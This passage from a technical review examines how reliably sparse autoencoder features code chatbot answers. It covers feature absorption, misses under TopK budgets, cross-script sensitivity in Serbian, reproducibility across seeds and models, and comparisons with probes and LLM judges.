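Chanin and colleagues count absorption conservatively. They take tokens that the relevant features miss but that a classifier trained on the model's activations gets right. They then test how much each feature affects the model's answer when it is asked for the token's first letter, and count a case only if one other feature clearly dominates. They say their count is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several features absorb the property together or where the main feature is weakly active. The method also does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has by then moved the information to another token.

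SAEBench uses a newer measure that checks which feature contributes most to the property's direction, but not whether this affects the model's answer. The blogger kubadvorak, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, compared the two measures on whether a word is capitalised. The newer measure detected absorption in 12% of cases, compared with 3% for random directions. The older measure detected none in 727 candidate tokens for Gemma 2 2B and none in 273 for the 9B model. The disagreement is real but small. The 12% comes from 130 cases, its confidence interval slightly overlaps the one for random directions, and capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench's measures, does not settle the matter because it excluded absorption on the grounds that it tests for one specific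 failure.

Researchers also use the word for different things. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, distinguish three meanings: the SAE has a feature only for the general property, a specific feature fails to activate on a given text, or a feature activates on an arbitrary part of its concept. Their theory concerns the first. Suppose $k$ specific concepts from one family are active together, and each consists of the shared direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. Coding them separately costs $\lambda k$ in sparsity, where $\lambda$ is the price of each active feature. Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The general feature alone is therefore cheaper when

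$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Here the SAE has a feature for "mathematics" but none for "algebra", the reverse of the earlier example. A researcher could count texts about mathematics without missing any, but would have no suitable feature for counting texts about algebra.

The dispute matters less when features are used to label text. If the mathematics feature is inactive on an answer about algebra, that is a miss whether or not the model uses another feature in its place. Absorption is also only one cause of misses, so a low absorption rate does not guarantee good sensitivity.

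### Misses caused by a fixed TopK budget

In a TopK SAE, a feature can become inactive even though its own score has not changed. Suppose the SAE keeps 128 features and the hedging feature ranks last among them with a score of 2.02, ahead of an excluded feature with 2.00. If rewording the sentence raises the other feature's score to 2.05, the hedging feature becomes inactive.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They trained SAEs of three widths on GPT-2 activations, each with three values of $k$, and recorded how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. These are the averages for rare features, meaning those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs:

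| What varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept, k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Keeping more features per input (a larger $k$) made rare features less stable, while width had little effect. A larger $k$ puts the cut-off among features with very similar scores. The share of inputs where the last feature kept and the first one dropped were nearly tied rose from 10% to 54%. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out after 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

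This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that SAEs with more active features have higher sensitivity. But Tian and colleagues used new texts modeled mostly on strong examples, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation in the original text, including weak ones that exist only because $k$ is large. So a larger $k$ may leave strong activations intact while adding fragile ones. Huang and colleagues also averaged the model's activations over each text before applying the SAE, which researchers don't usually do when coding documents.

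The team tried to fix the problem by training SAEs to keep a feature ranked above its closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, which still leaves many misses. It made almost no difference in Gemma 2 9B.

### Rewordings, languages and scripts

A feature for a topic should activate on that topic in any language the reader model understands. Karne tested this using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert text between the two exactly, so the wording and meaning stay the same.

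The test used features with labels about content that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Karne then checked whether the same features were active on other versions. The miss rates for two layers of Gemma 3 27B were:

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
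| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The average miss rate for Serbian across its two alphabets rose from 21.0% in the earlier layer to 30.1% in the later one, where it was about four times the English rate. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on the English, Russian and Latin Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. Karne suggests that the reader model was trained on too little Serbian Cyrillic. This explanation fits the order of the miss rates but is hard to confirm without the training data.

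These rates probably overstate the misses in ordinary coding. Karne recorded activations only on the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only on earlier tokens counted as a miss. Karne also chose features that were active in English and Russian, which favors those languages in the comparison. But the difference between the two alphabets does not depend on that choice. Someone comparing how often a chatbot hedges in English and in Serbian should measure the feature's sensitivity separately in each.

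Much smaller changes can also alter the set of active features. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model replace one word in a short text with a synonym. Only 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the reader model and SAE. None of the individual features they had selected switched on or off, but these had the highest or lowest activations and so were far from any cut-off. This suggests that ordinary rewording is unlikely to switch off a strongly active feature, even when many others change. Deliberately chosen replacements had much larger effects, so features are a poor safeguard against a writer trying to avoid detection.

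Long answers may also cause misses because they contain many properties at once. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested this with artificial data, combining inputs that each activated known features. The combined inputs rarely activated unexpected features, but some of the expected features did not activate.

### Remedies and the false alarms they add

The obvious remedy is to combine several features into one code and count an answer as hedged if any of them is active. Anthropic's researchers found signs that a concept is often spread across several related features. For example, one feature was active near the word "brain" where the brain-science feature was not. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. They added features to a small classifier one at a time and counted a new feature as representing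 the same property if it raised F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms, by more than 0.03.

But false alarms also add up, as in this made-up example with 100 hedged and 400 unhedged answers. At a threshold of 0.5, each feature is wrongly active on 4% of unhedged answers, independently of the others. The last column compares the code with the human codes.

| Code | Hedged answers found | False alarms | Krippendorff's alpha |
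|---|---|---|---|
| Main feature, threshold 0.5 | 60 | 16 | 0.61 |
| Main feature, threshold 0 | 66 | 40 | 0.55 |
| Three features, threshold 0.5 | 85 | 46 | 0.66 |
| Ten features, threshold 0.5 | 92 | 134 | 0.35 |

Adding two well-chosen features finds 25 more correct cases but raises 30 more false alarms, and agreement with people improves slightly. The next seven features add only seven correct cases but 88 false alarms. For a rare property, even three features may be too many. If 10 of 1,000 answers contain harmful advice and the error rates are the same, three features would find eight or nine of the 10 and raise about 114 false alarms.

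Joining features works best when all the texts that activate the more specific feature have the property. Adding an algebra feature to a count of mathematical texts produces few false alarms, since nearly every text that activates it is about mathematics. Joining works badly when dozens of narrow features have each absorbed a small part of the property. No one searching for "starts with S" would think to include a feature labelled "short", and including one for every such word would be much the same as writing a word list.

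Lowering the threshold helps only if the feature is weakly active on the missed texts. In the table, lowering it from 0.5 to 0 finds six more hedged answers but adds 24 false alarms. Going below zero normally finds nothing more, because the SAE has already removed the weak values. With a TopK SAE, a researcher could instead use the encoder's scores from before the cut-off, which would recover a hedging feature that narrowly missed the top k. But many unhedged answers will also have scores in that range. These scores are unlikely to help with absorption, because the encoder has learned to keep the general feature inactive on exactly those cases.

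Researchers can also choose a different SAE. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling tests, less sparse SAEs had fewer misses but more false alarms. Narrower SAEs have less absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that they merge properties that often occur together. (The title does not refer to hedging in text.) If polite answers tend to be hedged, a narrow SAE could combine politeness and hedging in one feature, which would give false alarms on polite answers that express certainty.

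*Matryoshka* SAEs are trained so that a small first group of features must reconstruct the activations on its own, which makes the SAE more likely to keep general features. Karvonen and colleagues found that these SAEs separate concepts much better but reconstruct activations slightly worse. Matryoshka SAEs also detected known features best in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data. But Tian and colleagues found that they too lose sensitivity as they get wider. Among the widest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest average sensitivity before filtering, at 0.78.

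Another design replaces single directions with groups. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found the months of the year spread over many ordinary features in Mistral-7B. The 12 most important features accounted for only 28% of the selected features' activation on month names, while two groups in their own SAE accounted for 67% on a similar measure. Such a group in effect joins several features into one code. Their tests on GPT-2 showed less absorption but worse reconstruction. Someone who wanted to count only mentions of December would still get false alarms from a group that covers all months, unless they also used the values within the group.

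A wider SAE may even help. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that general features lost to splitting should return once an SAE is large enough to hold both the general and the specific ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For word prefixes, places and species, the SAEs recovered every level of the hierarchy best at one of the two largest sizes. Some general features got worse as the SAE grew and then improved. This result depends on choosing the sparsity well, and it may not carry over to SAEs that read one token at a time. It does not necessarily conflict with Tian and colleagues' finding that features in wider SAEs are less sensitive on average, since that average covers thousands of features. A researcher who wants to count mathematics needs only one good feature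 for it, and a wider SAE could still contain that feature.

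## Whether the same feature reappears in another autoencoder or another model

To check whether a result depends on the coder, content analysts have another person code the same texts. The nearest equivalent for a feature is to train the SAE again with a different *seed*, the number that determines its random starting weights. Two SAEs with the same design and training data can learn different features if their seeds differ. If only one of them has a usable hedging feature, a published count of hedging depends partly on the choice of seed.

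### How researchers match features

Feature numbers are arbitrary in each SAE, so researchers first have to pair up features from the two SAEs. They usually compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two features with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The simplest rule pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other SAE, even if several features share a counterpart. A stricter rule uses the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. Under either rule, a pair counts as a match only if its similarity reaches a cut-off, often 0.7.

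Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied the one-to-one rule separately to the decoder directions and the encoder weights. They called a feature shared only if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The encoder condition can matter a lot. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found that in ordinary TopK SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M, fewer than 10% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, and fewer than 2% passed the full test. The choice between one-to-one and nearest matching seems to make little difference.

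A cut-off of 0.7 is also fairly loose. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees between matching features, so two features that both match a third can be at right angles to each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) chose their cut-offs after exploring the data, using 0.7 for SAEs on GPT-2 but 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

A yes-or-no match also hides partial matches. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) instead divide each feature's share of the total activity among the features of the other SAE, keeping the overall mismatch low. In two SAEs for a tiny model, they found a pair of features that both had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. The method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's activity to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's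 activity. The second feature was either broader or more strongly active on the same words.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

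Many unmatched features had good labels. One was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a detection test. The feature's counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and a label about characters inside longer words. A high label score therefore does not mean that another SAE would have the same feature.

The type of SAE also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the original L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even with similar numbers of active features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this in more detail. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear, as the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. They call a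 feature stable if this share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. They then compared several types of SAE, all with 16,384 features:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| Learned cut-offs | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
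| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 90.2% |

The L1 SAEs are the most reproducible but reconstruct the activations less accurately. Someone who needs only one good hedging feature might accept the lower accuracy. Longer training improves reproducibility up to a point, but in the main TopK setting the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

These comparisons may overstate reproducibility because retrained SAEs often share more of their training setup than they need to, whereas coders are supposed to work independently. Gerasimov and colleagues gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the original Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence of reproducibility than agreement between SAEs with different seeds.

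Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find *canonical* features, meaning a unique and complete set that cannot be broken down further. Leask and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2. In one experiment, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, such as one for the phrase "make sure", tended to reduce the error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Features with a close counterpart tended to increase the error, because the combined SAE then represented the same thing twice.

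They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature SAE, to see whether those directions were made of simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among others. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but many of the parts were recognisable.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several sizes and choose one that suits the task. This is reasonable for coding text, since human codebooks can also be coarse or fine. But the researcher should choose the size before comparing the chatbots, or they could pick whichever one gave the most interesting difference.

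### Which features come back

Features that fail to reappear differ systematically from those that do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of labels for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Given only a feature's label, GPT-5 predicted with 88% accuracy whether the feature was stable. A feature for hedging phrases seems more likely to reappear than one for a fragment of a word.

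The directions of unstable features lie mostly within a lower-dimensional subspace that is similar from one seed to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often find the same subspace but divide it differently. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 directions were unrestricted and another 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

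If different kinds of hedging occupied such a region, one SAE might divide them by wording and another by how uncertain the writer is. No single feature in one SAE would then have a match in the other, but a group of features from each could still pick out roughly the same answers. The artificial data show that this is possible, but the researchers do not claim that it explains every unstable feature.

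Training dozens of SAEs to check one feature takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single SAE. Their best predictor was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. When one stable and one unstable feature were picked at random, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. Crowding combined with five other statistics identified the stable feature 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

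They had expected the opposite, that every SAE would have to find the isolated features and that crowded areas would leave more room for variation. One explanation they offer is that crowded areas represent important concepts, which SAEs consistently devote many features to. For coding, this would mean that a hedging feature in a crowded area may be reproducible but cover only part of hedging, with its neighbours covering the rest.

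Testing reproducibility can also reveal suspect features that label scores miss. SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models can get high label scores, as an earlier section explained. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same for a randomly initialised GPT-2, but hardly any of its features were stable across seeds, whereas a large share of the trained GPT-2's features were.

### Atomic features and why the results differ

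Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about finding a common set of features. Their theory starts from the assumption that a model's vectors are sparse sums of fixed *atomic* directions, one for each basic concept. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which concept $i$ is present, and number the concepts from most to least common. They prove that, under certain conditions, a well-trained SAE with $m$ features recovers concept $i$ whenever

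$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $M$ is the total number of concepts and $C$ is a constant. The sum covers all the concepts too rare to be among the $m$ most common. As the SAE grows, the sum shrinks and more concepts pass the test. A concept that is common enough should therefore appear in every sufficiently large SAE, whatever else it learns.

The proof requires every pair of concepts to occur apart reasonably often (a separate version covers hierarchies) and the SAE to have the right number of active features. Even then, it guarantees recovery of fairly few concepts. If the prevalence of concepts falls with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the number of SAE features, $m$. Ignoring the constant, that is about 360 concepts for an SAE with 131,072 features. SAEs in the paper's simulations recovered many more.

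In their experiments, a much larger share of directions matched than in earlier work. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older way to find directions in data, the figure was at most 15%.

Some of the disagreement with Paulo and Belrose comes from asking different questions. The 70% refers to roughly 2,900 features in the smaller SAE, a number equal to only about 2% of the features in the largest one. Those features could appear in every SAE while most of the rest of a large SAE varied with the seed. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that more prevalent features were more likely to persist. A hedging feature should therefore be easier to reproduce than one for harmful advice, because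 hedging is more common. But frequency alone is a weak guide, given Lim and colleagues' 61%.

The matching rules also differ. Peng and colleagues required decoder directions to match, but not encoders. When they compared activations instead, 60% of the features from the 4,096-feature SAEs persisted for one embedding model and 66% for the other.

Embedding models may also be an easier case, because an SAE receives one vector for a whole text. An SAE that processes one token at a time has many features for punctuation and word fragments, the kind that Gerasimov and colleagues found least stable. Peng and colleagues leave to future work any tests on the token-by-token activations of ordinary language models.

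Training details can matter just as much. Lim and colleagues compared three SAEs with 64 active features per token and found that 64% of features were stable across them. Jedryszek and Crook used the same small model, but found a decoder match for under 10% of features. The two teams used different SAE sizes and training set-ups. Training length may explain part of the difference. Among features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

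Researchers also disagree about what leads SAEs to merge basic concepts. Leask and colleagues think larger SAEs tend to merge them. For example, a single feature for "blue square" is sparser than separate features for "blue" and "square". Peng and colleagues attribute merging to SAEs that are too small or allow too few active features. They found that general features declined temporarily at middling sizes, but the decline disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest. This supports their view, at least for embedding models, but it does not establish how many active features are right for a particular chatbot study.

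### Training SAEs to agree

Several teams have tried to make SAEs more reproducible by changing how they train them. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder, which computes all feature activations in one step, with a procedure that searches for the best sparse code for each vector separately. It also penalises features that are active together and have very similar directions. On two language models and two vision models, the average similarity between matched directions was 0.84, and the average correlation between matched activations was 0.78. These figures were 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six existing types of SAE.

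Without the penalty on similar features, the SAEs for Pythia-160M had slightly more similar directions across seeds (0.84 compared with 0.81), but about 3,200 of their 12,288 features were duplicates. High consistency can therefore be partly due to duplicate features.

On 113 classification tasks, the method's best single feature detected known categories in text about as well as the best single feature from ordinary SAEs. So the method improved reliability but not validity. It also takes more computing, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

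Jedryszek and Crook used a simpler method, a small penalty on large weights. The share of working features that passed the strict matching test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAEs they examined most closely, the number of working features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They also failed to get valid labels for 115 of 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, but got them for all 300 from the ordinary SAE.

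Another option is to train several ordinary SAEs and combine their features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. A similar method, merging several runs of a topic model, improved agreement with human categories.

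### Other language models and fine-tuned versions

Changing the reader model is a stronger test of whether a result depends on the instrument. To match features between two language models, researchers run the same text through both and pair the features whose activations correlate most. They cannot compare the features' directions directly, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions and arrange them differently.

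Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, paired features across related models, such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and tested whether the paired features had a similar arrangement in each model. One of their measures was how well directions in the two sets of features line up. Another was whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For almost all pairs of layers after the first, alignment was significantly higher than for random pairings. The results for distances were weaker.

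Before measuring this, Lan and colleagues removed pairs where a feature responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and kept only pairs whose top tokens shared a word, so the results describe a selection of the better matches. They describe the features as weakly universal and note that different SAEs do not consistently find the same ones. They also needed models that split text into the same tokens, which rules out many comparisons. Coding whole documents avoids that restriction, because each feature then has one value per document, however the model splits the text.

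Peng and colleagues compared two embedding models from different developers. Of the 131,072 features in each SAE, about 11,000 (8%) had a match in the other SAE with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had a match with a correlation of at least 0.5. Matched features include ones for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings.

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, creates a more common version of the problem. A developer may release an SAE for a base model, while a researcher wants to use the fine-tuned version as the reader. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, tested two cases. The activations of a Mistral-7B model tuned for mathematics had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the base model's, and the base model's SAE still worked reasonably well. For a version of Gemma 2B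 tuned for Python code, the similarity was 0.67 and the SAE did much worse, although some features seemed to carry over. The Gemma version had gone through an extra round of tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which model family is more robust. Earlier work by Kissane and colleagues found that a fairly small amount of further training can repair such an SAE.

Even after an SAE is repaired, its features may respond to somewhat different text than before, so their labels and error rates need to be checked again. Researchers who only want to code text can usually avoid this rechecking by running all of the text through the base model, including answers written by fine-tuned chatbots.

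### Testing whether two features give the same codes

Features with similar directions can have different codes. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two features can have exactly the same direction and never be active together, or be at right angles and always be active together, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. The earlier example of feature sharding, with one feature active after "the" and another after possessives, is a milder case of features that share a direction but are never active together.

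Features with similar directions often have similar activations. For GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found that the two kinds of similarity were closely related once the cosine was above 0.5. Lim and colleagues compared each stable feature's activations with those of its best match and found a median correlation of 0.90. The median for the next-best match was 0.03 or less.

But a high correlation between activations can still hide many disagreements about documents. Suvorikova and colleagues compare activations with a kind of cosine. If two features have the values $u_t$ and $v_t$ on token $t$, their similarity is

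$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

where each sum covers all the tokens. Suppose two hedging features from different SAEs each code 100 answers of equal length. Both have the value 5 on one token in the same 20 answers. The first also has the value 0.3 on one token in 20 other answers. The second has the value 0.3 on one token in only five other answers, two of which are among the first feature's 20, with the same token active. Everything else is zero.

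The similarity $\rho$ is about 0.998, because a value of 5 counts far more than 0.3 after squaring. But with a threshold of zero, the first feature codes 40 answers as hedged and the second codes 25. Their codes differ on 21 answers, and Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, their codes match on every answer.

A direct test would treat the two features as two coders. The researcher would set both thresholds on other texts, code the same sample of answers with each feature, and calculate alpha. If the original feature has no obvious match, the researcher could search the second SAE for the feature or group of features whose codes agree best with the original's on half of the sample, then calculate alpha on the other half. Using the same answers for both steps would exaggerate the agreement, because the search covers thousands of features.

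The sample should consist of chatbot answers, because agreement can depend on the texts. Suvorikova and colleagues found that five SAEs for their tiny model differed by 2.6% more on stories about family than on stories about animals, but they found no clear difference in three larger models with ten seeds each. They calculated a confidence interval by resampling whole documents, because tokens from the same document are not independent.

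It is also worth calculating alpha for each chatbot separately and checking whether both features give a similar difference between the chatbots. People still need to code some of the answers, because two features that both respond to every "may" would agree almost perfectly while wrongly counting the uses that give permission or name the month.

### Using the model's own neurons

Studying a model's neurons directly avoids the variation between SAEs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire argue that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. They found that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role. AI agents described the neurons, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage,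 with 95% accuracy against random text.

Neurons are attractive for coding text because everyone who downloads the same model gets the same ones. Researchers don't have to choose a seed, width or number of active features. But a different reader model would have different neurons, so researchers would still have to check whether a result holds for another reader.

The 95% figure has the same weakness as the label scores for SAE features, because random passages rarely contain near misses. Such a test could not show whether a "hedging" neuron ignores "may" when the word gives permission. Tigges and colleagues also sort neurons mainly by their role inside the model, and treat similarity between the texts that activate them as secondary. A neuron could have a single role and still respond to texts that no codebook would group together. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons respond to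 unrelated things, such as a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

Neuron activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Tigges and colleagues found that both extremes matter in the model's computation. A researcher using neurons would also have to decide whether to code a strongly negative value as the presence of the property, as its opposite, or as something else.

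## How feature-based coding compares with simpler methods

Two SAEs can agree on which answers hedge and both be wrong, so researchers need texts with labels that did not come from an SAE to check whether a feature is right. Some labels record a fact outside the text, such as the party of the politician who gave a speech, and a feature that predicts such a fact has some criterion validity. Other labels are human judgments, such as whether a comment is toxic, and include the annotators' mistakes. With either kind of label, researchers can run simpler methods on the same texts and check whether the SAE adds anything.

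### Using one feature or many

Most of these tests do not use a single feature as a code. They train a classifier on many features at once, usually by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features' pooled values $v_i(d)$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{hedged}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i v_i(d))}}$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$ to fit labeled texts. The classifier can correct for a feature's errors. Suppose a hedging feature also activates on "may" in "You may use either pan", and another feature activates only on permission. The classifier can cancel the false positive by giving the permission feature a negative weight, but a researcher who uses the hedging feature alone can't make this correction.

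A good score, whether for a combination of features or for a single feature, doesn't show that a feature's label is right. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports three examples, measured by AUC, the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. A feature that activates on strings of numbers had an AUC of 0.78 for headlines from the Obama years. A third, which activates mainly on punctuation, had an AUC of 0.82 for telling AI-written text from human text. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space.

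A correctly labelled feature can also fail on new texts. The team found a feature for mentions of living rooms that had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

### Two benchmarks that disagree

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report that SAE features often beat both a classifier based on word counts and an ordinary probe on the reader model's activations. They used Gemma 2 models as readers and tested mainly safety-related tasks, such as detecting toxic comments, harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards). For each text, they summed each feature's activations over all the tokens and *binarised* the sums, setting those above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0. A logistic regression then classified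 the texts using all the features. Average F1 scores were above 0.85 with the larger models.

Kantamneni and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they compared SAE probes with five kinds of ordinary classifier trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. To mimic a researcher who has to pick a method in advance, they chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with only the ordinary methods available and once with SAE probes added. This procedure chose SAE probes for 14 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

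SAE probes gave no meaningful average advantage when the team varied the number of training texts from 2 to 1,024, made one class rare, or deliberately corrupted up to half the labels. SAEs might have been expected to help more when labels were scarce, because their features already resemble concepts.

The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
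|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to the SAE classifier | All | Last only; all in a follow-up |
| Features used | All, binarised | The 16 or 128 that differ most between classes |
| Tokens given to the ordinary probe | Last only | Last only; all in a follow-up |
| Word-count baseline | Yes | No |

Gallifant and colleagues gave the SAE classifier an advantage by letting it use every token. If a long comment has an insult near the start, a sum over all tokens includes the insult directly, while the ordinary probe reads only the last token and depends on whatever trace of the insult remains there. Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this matters on a random subset of their tasks. SAE probes won 2.2% of comparisons when both methods used the last token, and 19.6% when only the SAE probe used all the tokens. When the ordinary probe also used all the tokens, with a learned rule for weighting them,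 SAE probes won 8.7%.

That probably explains a good part of the disagreement, but it may not explain all of it. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies examined pooling, and that isolating the cause would require using the same model, data, feature selection and classifier. Binarising seems a less likely cause, since Kantamneni and colleagues tried it and found no significant benefit. The advantage also isn't uniform within the first study. In its table for untranslated toxic comments in several languages, SAE features scored higher in three of six comparisons and the model's own activations scored higher in the other three, with gaps of at most 0.014.

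Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison is the fairer test of whether an SAE adds anything to the reader model's activations. But someone coding chatbot answers could skip activations and use a word list or an LLM judge. Wu and colleagues included both kinds of alternative in a 2025 benchmark of 500 concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) report in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that four simpler methods, including logistic regression on activations and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE.

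Work from 2026 mostly supports the negative result. On *SynthSAEBench*'s artificial data, whose labels are all correct, ordinary classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. However, the classifiers were trained on over a million labelled examples, and few studies of text have that many. The newer SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older ones on SAEBench's classification tasks but did only slightly better on the 113 tasks. When Korznikov and colleagues let classifiers use five features, their partly random SAEs came within 3–8% of fully trained ones. A decent classification score is therefore fairly weak evidence that training found meaningful features.

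### Finding categories with an SAE and measuring them without it

A researcher can also use an SAE to find a category and then measure it by other means. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, do this with a method called HypotheSAEs. It looks for properties of texts that predict some outcome, such as how many people click on a headline:

1. Train a small SAE on an embedding model's vectors for the texts. The SAEs had between 32 and 4,096 features, depending on the dataset.
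2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave only 20 features.
3. Have GPT-4o write three candidate labels for each feature from ten strongly and ten weakly activating texts. Keep the label that best predicts which other texts activate the feature strongly.
4. Give the label to GPT-4o-mini, which decides whether it applies to each text in a held-out set.
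5. Test whether these decisions predict the outcome.

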